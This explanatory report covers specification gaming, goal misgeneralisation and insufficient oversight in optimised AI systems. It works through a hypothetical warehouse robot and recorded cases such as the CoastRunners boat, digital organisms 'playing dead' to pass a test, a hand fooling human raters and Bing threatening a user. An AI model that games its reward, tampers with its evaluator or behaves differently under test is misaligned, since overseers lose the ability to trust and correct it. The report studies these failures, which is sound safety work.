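# Specification Gaming, Brittle Generalisation and Insufficient Oversight in Optimised AI Systems

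## What the three failures are

Engineers train most modern AI systems by optimisation instead of writing them out as rules. They choose a score, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the system in whatever way raises that score. This method produced the game-playing programs of the 2010s and today's chatbots and coding agents. Three failures recur in systems trained this way. In specification gaming, a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In brittle generalisation, it behaves well throughout training but badly in new situations. In insufficient oversight, the people or programs that check its work miss errors or even reward them.

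A hypothetical warehouse robot shows how each of these failures happens. The robot takes parcels off a trolley, scans each one and puts it on a dispatch belt. The company wants every parcel placed on the belt once, undamaged, but it gives the robot one point per scan because scanner beeps are easy to count.

### How engineers make an optimised system

The robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into its next action. A chatbot's policy turns the conversation so far into the next piece of text. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, which is made of layers of connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm changes the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that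 the model performs better.

To do that, the algorithm needs a number that measures the model's performance. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an objective function that is large when the model performs badly and small when it performs well, so training reduces it. People usually call this a loss. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, which has the opposite sign and which training increases. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. In the warehouse it is the scanner's counter, and elsewhere it may be a test program, a human rater or another AI model.

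The intended objective is what the company wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The scan count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that training optimises instead. Rudner and Toner illustrate the difference with a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug in good time without breaking anything, which Rudner and Toner call the ideal specification. The design specification is the formula given to the robot, which encourages some distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong location. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

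The policy also depends on where the system practises. Its training distribution is the range of situations it learns from, each with its frequency: for the robot, eight months of shifts in one building. Deployment means putting the system to real use. With $\pi$ for the policy, $R$ for the reward and $p_0$ for the training distribution, training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward,

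$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_0}[R(\pi, s)]$$

whereas the company cares about

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^*}[U(\pi, s)]$$

where $U$ is the intended objective and $p^*$ is the distribution of situations in deployment. A policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short, on the intended objective, of the best policy available.

Developers first pre-train a general-purpose language model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training, build it into a product, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. They use reinforcement learning, which takes several forms, mainly in post-training.

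Basic reinforcement learning is trial and error. At first the warehouse robot's arm moves more or less at random. When a parcel happens to cross the scanner's beam, the algorithm makes the movements that led to the beep slightly more likely next time, whether or not the parcel reaches the belt. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Training aims for the highest total reward over the long run, so the warehouse robot can learn to drive to the trolley even though doing so earns nothing by itself.

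It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip or a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, labellers compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Hundreds of these judgements were enough to teach the move. Because people are slow, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how good a person would find an output, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for the output's quality. Reward models learn what people approve of, and as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, people can approve of things that don't benefit them.

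For some tasks, a program can do the grading. Bengio and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward depends on an objective check, such as whether a proof is correct, and developers use it for mathematics and programming. No human rates the output, so the model can't earn reward by flattering a rater. But the check covers only what it was built to test. If a test suite runs a program on twenty inputs, any program that gets those twenty right will be rewarded, even one that contains only a list of the twenty answers.

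### Gaming the count

Suppose that a robot working as the company intends puts 60 parcels an hour on the belt and earns 60 points. During training, the search finds a policy that earns more points, in which the robot waves one parcel in front of the scanner. The scanner beeps 900 times an hour and the belt stays empty. This policy scores 15 times as high on the proxy but zero on the intended objective. If 60 parcels an hour is the best any policy can do, the policy's regret is 60 parcels an hour. No part has malfunctioned, and the training algorithm has worked as designed.

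The usual definition of specification gaming, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a boat in a video game that circles to hit the same bonus blocks instead of finishing its race. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a testable version with two conditions: developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly with the evaluator. A robot that drops parcels before scanning them meets only the first condition, so this is poor performance rather than specification gaming.

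Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some reserve that term for exploits learned during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to any exploit of an evaluator, including one that appears after training. A narrower term, "reward-seeking", means a tendency to change behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. A robot with this tendency would haul parcels on days when its reward depended on a camera over the belt, and wave them at the scanner on days when its reward depended on the scanner.

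A loophole can lie in the environment as well as in the reward formula. Dharna and colleagues separate cases where the training signal is open to gaming from cases where the system breaks a constraint that the developers thought their environment imposed. Waving a parcel is an example of the first kind. If the robot instead found that knocking on the scanner's casing registers a parcel that isn't there, it would be breaking the constraint that only parcels make the scanner beep, which nobody had thought to state.

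A behaviour can be surprising without being gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare their cases with Move 37, a pivotal move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. The same kind of search produced it, but it was welcome because the designers wanted the program to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell the good from the bad. Any count of gaming cases therefore depends on someone's interpretation of what the designers intended, which they may never have written down.

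The scan count was a reasonable choice. While human workers staffed the warehouse, they scanned each parcel once, so scans tracked deliveries almost perfectly. The count stopped tracking deliveries when it became the thing to maximise. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) takes the law from economics and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses is normally a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

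How soon the link breaks depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training or search pushes towards a higher proxy score. Under light pressure, the warehouse robot might do nothing worse than handle items briskly, and the company would be pleased with its scan count. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed. On this account, better training makes a careful specification more important.

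### A new building

The engineers notice the waving and fix the reward by fitting a sensor to the belt. The robot now earns a point only when a new parcel arrives there intact. We assume this reward is correct, so $R$ and $U$ agree in the training building.

In that building the belt runs beneath a green exit sign, so "carry the parcel to the belt" and "carry the parcel to the green sign" earn identical rewards on every shift. The data fit both goals equally well, so which one the network learns depends on the learning method's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. A bright green rectangle may well be easier to pick out than a grey belt.

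Then the company moves the robot to a second building. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or checked on and those it later encounters, here from $p_0$ to $p^*$. Some shift is hard to avoid for robots. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gives as examples people who get in the way, materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle, and mechanical wear. Brittle generalisation occurs when behaviour that was good in training breaks down under such a shift, which can happen in two distinct ways.

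One form of brittle generalisation is loss of competence. For example, a robot's wheels slip on a new, polished floor and parcels end up all over the aisle, so anyone walking past can see that something is wrong.

The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The robot's wheels grip, and it steers round people, lifts each parcel gently and stacks it neatly, but in front of the fire exit. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) that this can happen even when the specification is correct. Langosco and colleagues had made the same distinction between capability and goal that year. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) paraphrases it as the difference between competence at reaching targets and the validity of the targets.

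Language models, like robots, can fail this way. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the model had to ask for two unknown values. Gopher then asked the right questions for expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, it still asked something first, such as "What's 6?" Every example had contained a question, so the examples were consistent with both "ask, then answer" and "ask for what is missing".

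*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the idea formally. An agent might learn a rival goal in place of the true one. Some environments distinguish the two goals, to a degree set by a constant $C$, and the rest do not. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of meeting a distinguishing environment in training and $\beta$ the probability in deployment, with $0 \le \alpha < \beta \le 1$. The worrying case has $\alpha$ close to zero and $\beta$ close to one. For the warehouse robot, $\alpha$ is exactly zero and $\beta$ is exactly one. Good training results are little comfort when $\alpha$ is near zero, because a robot that has learned the sign and a robot that has learned the belt produce nearly the same record until deployment.

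*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) attributes specification gaming to a flawed specification and goal misgeneralisation to one that leaves too much open. A practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the evaluator would reward the behaviour. Waving is specification gaming because it scores highly on the scan counter, while stacking parcels at the fire exit is goal misgeneralisation because the belt sensor would give it no reward.

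The line between specification gaming and brittle generalisation is not sharp, though. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition, training in a single building with a sign over the belt was a specification error. Reward models can involve both failures. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a reward model can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, because many different functions fit the same feedback. A policy that then exploits the reward model is gaming its specification, and the flaw it exploits is the reward model's brittle generalisation.

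### The inspection

The second building has no belt sensor because the engineers fitted one only for training. Head office sends an inspector, who draws fifty entries from the scan log. Each shows a parcel, a time and a single scan. The robot is no longer waving parcels, and it passes the inspection.

The log doesn't record where parcels ended up, so an inspector who reads only the log will miss the fault, however many entries they read. Even if the sign misled the robot with only one parcel in twenty, an inspector who tracked down fifty random parcels would miss the fault with probability $0.95^{50}$, about 8%.

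Oversight means that people or other models check and correct a system's behaviour during training and use. It can fail by missing an error or, more seriously, by reinforcing one. If the company makes inspection results part of the reward for the next round of training, the inspector becomes an evaluator, and each pass that overlooks parcels stacked at the fire exit strengthens the habit of stacking them there.

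One reason oversight can be insufficient is that thorough checking takes too much time. Amodei and colleagues imagine judging a cleaning robot by how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers rely on quicker questions, such as whether any dirt is visible. Overseers may also be unable to judge the work, however much time they have. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as a system's capabilities pull further ahead of its overseer's, and give the example of a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo. The warehouse company has only the first problem, since anyone who walked the floor would find the parcels. There may be no such simple check for a long proof or a large program.

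### Where the grouping comes from

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. In the first kind, the objective is wrong, so even perfect learning from unlimited data would end badly. In the second, the designer has the right objective, or at least a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often is impractical, so the system has to extrapolate from few samples. In the third, the objective is right, but the system learns badly because the data is poor or the model is too limited.

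Under these headings they placed five research problems, each with a question about the cleaning robot. For side effects, will it knock over a vase because that is quicker? For reward hacking, will it switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess? For scalable oversight, can it learn to bin sweet wrappers but set aside a stray phone if it can only rarely ask the owners? For safe exploration, will it experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket? For distributional shift, will habits from the office do harm on a factory floor? The vase and socket examples fit the warehouse robot's three failures only loosely, because the objective ignores the vase and the harm at the socket happens while the robot is still learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects of the harm that such frameworks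 fail to address.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) divides the problems differently, using small test environments. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the designers want. If the reward and the performance function disagree, the problem is one of specification. If they agree and the agent still does badly, it is one of robustness. The waving robot is a specification problem, and the robot at the fire exit is a robustness problem.

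A third heading, assurance, followed in 2018. *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICLR workshop outline, credits the full scheme to Ortega and colleagues. In this scheme, specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same headings in its briefs for policymakers.

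Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" for the problem of supplying a good enough training signal on a limited budget. Assurance is slightly different because it concerns checks on the resulting system. The term "insufficient oversight" covers both, because the results of those checks may later be used as a reward in training.

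## Recorded cases in reinforcement learning and surveys of reward designers

The warehouse robot is hypothetical, but researchers have been recording real cases like it since the 1980s. Most come from games and simulators, where training runs are inexpensive and anyone can replay the video to see what the system did. These anecdotes show that the failures happen, but surveys of people who write reward functions give a better idea of how common the underlying mistakes are.

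### Five cases

In 2016 OpenAI included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the route and does not directly depend on progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in a large circle, timed to hit them as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Circling also scored more than was possible by completing the course normally, so a better learning algorithm would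 not have fixed the problem.

In the second case, which Krakovna and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the red block on a blue one of the same size puts its bottom face one block's height above the table. Turning the red block upside down on the table does the same, and is far easier than lifting it, lining it up and letting go, so the arm flipped the block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to forget until the arm's behaviour makes them obvious.

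In the Atari game Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of platforms and moves on to the next round after changing the colour of every one. In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents to play it using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a policy and keeps the ones that score well. They wanted agents that played well and used the game's score as the reward. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases, quotes their account. One agent triggered a bug that stopped the game from advancing to the second round. The platforms began to blink and the agent gained close to a million points within the time limit, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Another agent lured an opponent into following it off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated this indefinitely.

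Researchers have also used simulated evolution to design bodies. In 2008, Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump, and scored each one by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A creature couldn't raise that block just by being tall, but the winners grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which swung the block into the air without a jump. Sims had seen something similar in 1994, when creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over.

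The fifth case is a failure of oversight as well as of specification. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that responded to the test's inputs by "playing dead", then copied quickly outside the test. The researcher randomised the inputs to make the test harder to detect, but organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed. The organisms did not need to understand the test for this to happen, because the system deleted only mutants that copied quickly during the test and kept any that copied quickly only elsewhere.

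### Krakovna's list

All five cases are on a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, started in April 2018 by merging several earlier collections. A case can be added only if someone notices the behaviour and describes it publicly, in a paper, blog post, video or tweet. Anyone can then submit it through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it counts as gaming or is just a surprising solution.

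The list began with 30 examples and had around 60 by April 2020. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna says it has over 70. A copy mistakenly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* has 69 entries, with sources up to 2023, and lists each case's intended and misspecified goals. Those 69 entries break down as follows.

| Kind of system | Entries | Example |
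|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary and genetic algorithms | 26 | A program meant to repair a sorting routine made it output an empty list, which counts as sorted |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 | A simulated robot meant to flip pancakes threw them as high as it could, because the reward was time off the ground |
| Language models | 7 | A summariser trained only on an automatic text-similarity score wrote gibberish |
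| Agents trained on a reward model | 5 | An agent playing Pong bounced the ball back and forth without scoring |
| Other | 7 | A game-playing program paused Tetris for ever to avoid losing |

The reward-model entries include a simulated hand that fooled its human raters by hovering between the camera and an object.

The list is valuable as evidence mainly because its cases are varied. The systems used different algorithms, and their designers worked decades apart and were mostly unconnected, so it would be hard to blame every case on one bad method or one careless team. Krakovna told AI Impacts that the evidence is strong for specification gaming and weaker for goal misgeneralisation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) agrees, and describes examples of goal misgeneralisation as sparse, open to interpretation and not in themselves harmful. Even for specification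 gaming, the review found it unclear whether the problem would become extreme enough to pose an existential risk.

The list can't show how often gaming happens, because nobody keeps a matching list of training runs in which the agent did what its designers wanted. The true number of cases is also unknown. It is surely higher than the seventy listed, since a researcher who sees an agent gaming its reward will usually just correct the reward without reporting it.

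The listed cases also aren't a fair sample. People share striking cases, such as a boat that catches fire and still wins on points, but few would write up a robot that takes corners slightly too wide because of a badly weighted penalty. Publicity also affects the count. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, reports a number of new submissions after a burst of attention. The growth from 30 entries to over 70 therefore isn't evidence that gaming became more common.

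Accounts of these cases also differ in their details. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's reward as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide learning, while OpenAI says it was simply the game's score. The designers had in fact adopted a ready-made score without checking what it measured, so the case does not show that designers should avoid shaping rewards. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists the Lego reward as getting the block's underside above a threshold, whereas Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for height. The same copy has an entry about an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intended feature of the game. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the timing of the CoastRunners case as "post-deployment", though it happened in an internal benchmark.

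The entries for language models are the most debatable. One concerns Galactica, a model that Meta released to help scientists write papers. It made up references, sometimes attributing them to real authors. This might be specification gaming, if training rewarded text that merely looked like a scientific paper, but the model might equally not have known the right references. Krakovna accepts that distinguishing specification gaming from a failure of capability is a judgement call in such cases.

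Few of the listed failures hurt anyone. *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims*, a forum post asking for better evidence, says that almost all of the available examples come from demonstrations or toy environments. The exceptions on Krakovna's list include Galactica and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened a user. Incident reports are a better source on harm from chatbots, medical software and other products in use. Faults are easy to catch early in a simulator, so the mildness of the listed failures is partly a good sign about testing, but it gives little idea of what the same faults would do in systems nobody was monitoring.

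### Reward functions for self-driving cars

A survey that starts from reward functions instead of known failures can show what share of them are flawed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real vehicles. They included all 13 papers they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six more from respected venues closer to the driving field. For ten of the papers they reconstructed the reward in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

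The first check is for reward shaping. A car that earns reward only on arrival may drive around for a long time without learning anything, so designers add smaller rewards for behaviour they associate with good driving. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this, and thought two more arguably did. Some papers penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Others rewarded staying near the centre of the lane.

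Shaping can be safe. A bicycle-riding agent from 1998, another entry on Krakovna's list, earned reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The cure is to pay for changes in a quantity $\Phi$ that depends only on the agent's situation, such as its closeness to the goal. Each step from situation $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

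where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 1$, whatever the bicycle gains on the way in it loses on the way out, and a full circle earns exactly zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight discussed a guarantee of this kind or separated the shaping from the true reward.

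The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher reward.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 30 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 50 − 30 = 20 points and staying parked earns nothing. Raising the penalty to 60 puts the two drives in the right order, at −10 and 0. The third check asks whether the penalty is large enough, by finding the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

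$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

$G$ is the total reward for a drive. With the 60-point penalty, $0 = 100p - 10(1-p)$, so $p = 1/11$. Any car that completes more than one trip in eleven scores higher than a parked one, even though it may crash every six kilometres. The designer would need a penalty of five million points to require 500,000 kilometres between collisions.

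Knox and colleagues compared the break-even points of the nine reward functions with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest function broke even at a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, because they multiplied teenagers' collision rate by an estimated 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. Still, a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error.

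Small collision penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty is too large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

These results are less alarming than they sound, because in the example above, completing the trip safely earns 100 points under either penalty, more than crashing or staying parked, so a perfect driver would still score highest. The wrong ranking matters when a car can't yet drive safely and someone uses its score to choose between policies or to decide whether it is ready for the road. In the fourth check, which looked for loopholes that agents had learned to exploit, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic ones. They did find a milder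 case, in which a racing car failed to take the best line because its reward kept it near the centre of the track.

They suspect that trial and error had already removed the worst loopholes. All eight research teams that described their design process had written a reward, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until satisfied. This process catches obvious faults, such as a boat going in circles, but works less well for faults that appear only after longer training or in a different setting. Most of the closely studied papers that used shaped rewards also judged their agents by measures other than the reward, which makes it hard to tell whether a collision came from a bad reward or from incomplete learning.

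Progress on ways to check a reward in advance has been slow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, and judged it impractical to look for unintended incentives by hand in such a complex domain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function's rankings match a person's, though the result may be unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

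### Experts writing rewards by trial and error

Published papers show only a team's final reward function. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design one. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function this way. They called these participants experts, but 29 were students, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities.

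Each participant had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and assigned a reward to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. One point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise was a correct reward, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

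Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards by calculating a near-optimal policy for each one, so that poor learning could not affect the result, and measuring how long the policy kept the agent from being hungry. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced a policy as good as the correct reward did, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) would have led even an excellent learner to do the wrong thing.

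One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for neither. This looks reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant the states are, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water drinking for ever while the agent goes hungry. In the small grid, the longest walk from water to food takes nine steps, and the chance of finishing it without becoming thirsty is $0.9^9$, about 39%. Staying at the water guarantees 0.3 every step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants had rated states by how good they were in themselves, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. They identify this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. As in CoastRunners, collecting a small reward that seems harmless once becomes the agent's whole strategy when it can do so without limit.

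The study also tested whether people overfit their rewards, tuning them so closely to one algorithm or its settings that they work badly with others. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored 138,092 over training with one of these algorithms, against 1,031 for the submitted one. The gap needed to count as clearly outperforming was much smaller, at 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four extra steps without hunger per episode. Participants had tried about four rewards each, which gave them several chances to cross this threshold, so the 68% is a rather generous count.

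The computer experiments are stronger evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. In one case, a reward that did well with a discount factor of 0.8 did very badly at 0.99. A designer who tunes a reward until the agent behaves as intended has therefore learned how that reward works with that algorithm, but perhaps very little about the reward itself.

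All of this took place in a single gridworld, chosen because the researchers knew exactly what counted as success. Most real tasks have no such exact measure, which probably makes rewards harder to design. Professionals, however, have more than an hour to design a reward, and colleagues to check their work. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, have since extended the question to people without AI expertise, comparing how well they can direct a system by stating a goal and by writing a reward. None of these studies followed a flawed reward into a product, so they can show that such rewards are common among the people and papers examined, but not how often they cause harm.

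## The argument that the failures share one structure

Surveys of reward designers show that flawed rewards are common, but they don't explain why specification gaming, brittle generalisation and insufficient oversight keep occurring together. All three may occur because designers can't give an optimised system their intention directly and instead give it a measurable substitute, which they have reason to trust only in familiar cases. The failures could also be three separate problems in a young technology.

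### Four premises

Several researchers have proposed versions of this argument. Their common core has four premises:

1. The intended objective reaches the system only through a proxy.
2. The proxy reliably tracks the intended objective only on cases that someone has considered, trained on or checked.
3. Optimisation or deployment moves the system beyond those cases.
4. Correction relies on an evaluator with the same blind spots as the proxy.

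If all four hold, a system can score well, do the wrong thing and go uncorrected.

Specification gaming comes from premise 1 and the effect of optimisation in premise 3. The warehouse company rewarded scans, and training produced parcel-waving, which nobody had considered. Brittle generalisation comes from premise 2 and the effect of deployment in premise 3, as when the robot left the only building it had trained in. Insufficient oversight comes from premise 4, since the inspector's scan log misses the same things as the scan counter.

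Premise 1 covers goal misgeneralisation only if it is read broadly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from cases where the specification is flawed. The belt sensor was correct, but the network received only the sensor's readings in one building, not its rule, and those readings fit the green sign just as well. So "proxy" has to mean the reward as sampled in training, as well as the formula behind it. Much of the argument depends on whether this extension is reasonable.

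Premise 4 is the easiest to avoid, because the company could send someone to walk the floor. The first three premises are enough for a failure to happen, and the fourth explains why it lasts. Together, the four imply that nothing in the process guarantees good behaviour in new cases. Neural networks often handle such cases well, so failure isn't certain.

### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

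*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of the mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers, using $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the measure.

Noise alone is enough to produce the regressional effect. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, then choosing the policy with the highest $M$ also favours policies whose noise happens to be high. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a policy that scores 10 points above average on $M$ will be, on average, only 5 points above average on $G$. This effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless, because a higher $M$ still means a higher expected $G$.

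The extremal effect is more serious. Extreme values of the measure can occur in conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been only an approximation that worked in the range people had observed, or a different process may take over, as when the wind exceeds an instrument's design limit and the readings come out too low. In CoastRunners, score and progress rose together on an ordinary run but not in the lagoon.

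The causal effect occurs when someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks raises the measured result without anyone learning more. Knocking on the scanner's casing to register a parcel is the warehouse equivalent. The adversarial effect involves another agent with goals of its own. In the standard illustration, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this story as possibly legendary.

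In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar matched these effects to stages in building a system. They started with the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the formula given to the system) and the revealed specification (the objective its behaviour suggests). They added the model specification, which is the best reward the chosen formalism can express, and the implementation specification, which is the code that runs, including any bugs.

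| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't express everything the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The system tampers with its reward, for example by overwriting it | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Robustness failures, including a trained system that pursues a goal of its own | None in particular |

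Adversarial effects have no row because an adversary can exploit any gap between the ideal and the implementation. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure whether the model specification marks the boundary between regressional and extremal effects.

On this account, premise 1 describes a series of stages, each an imperfect stand-in for the one before. The robot at the fire exit belongs in the last row. Krakovna and Kumar noted that if the goal a system has learned is treated as a specification, the last gap can take any of the four Goodhart forms. "Carry it to the sign" is then an extremal failure, because the measure worked in one building and failed in another. But the chain has no stage for oversight, so it supports only part of the argument.

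### Splitting the error into parts

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, start from a standard result in statistics. Let $\mathcal{L}(f)$ be the loss of a model $f$ over all the situations it will meet in use. The best conceivable model is $f^*$, and $f_{\text{class}}$ is the best that the chosen kind of network can represent. The model that best fits the training data is $f_{\text{data}}$, and $\hat{f}$ is the one that training actually produces. The excess risk, meaning the amount by which $\hat{f}$ falls short of $f^*$, then splits into three:

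$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{f}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat{f}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{data}}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{class}}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

Approximation error arises because the network is too limited, estimation error because the training data is a finite and perhaps biased sample, and optimisation error because training stops short of the best fit. For the robot in the second building, nearly all of the excess risk is estimation error, because its network could easily have represented "carry the parcel to the belt" and training found a policy that fit the data almost perfectly.

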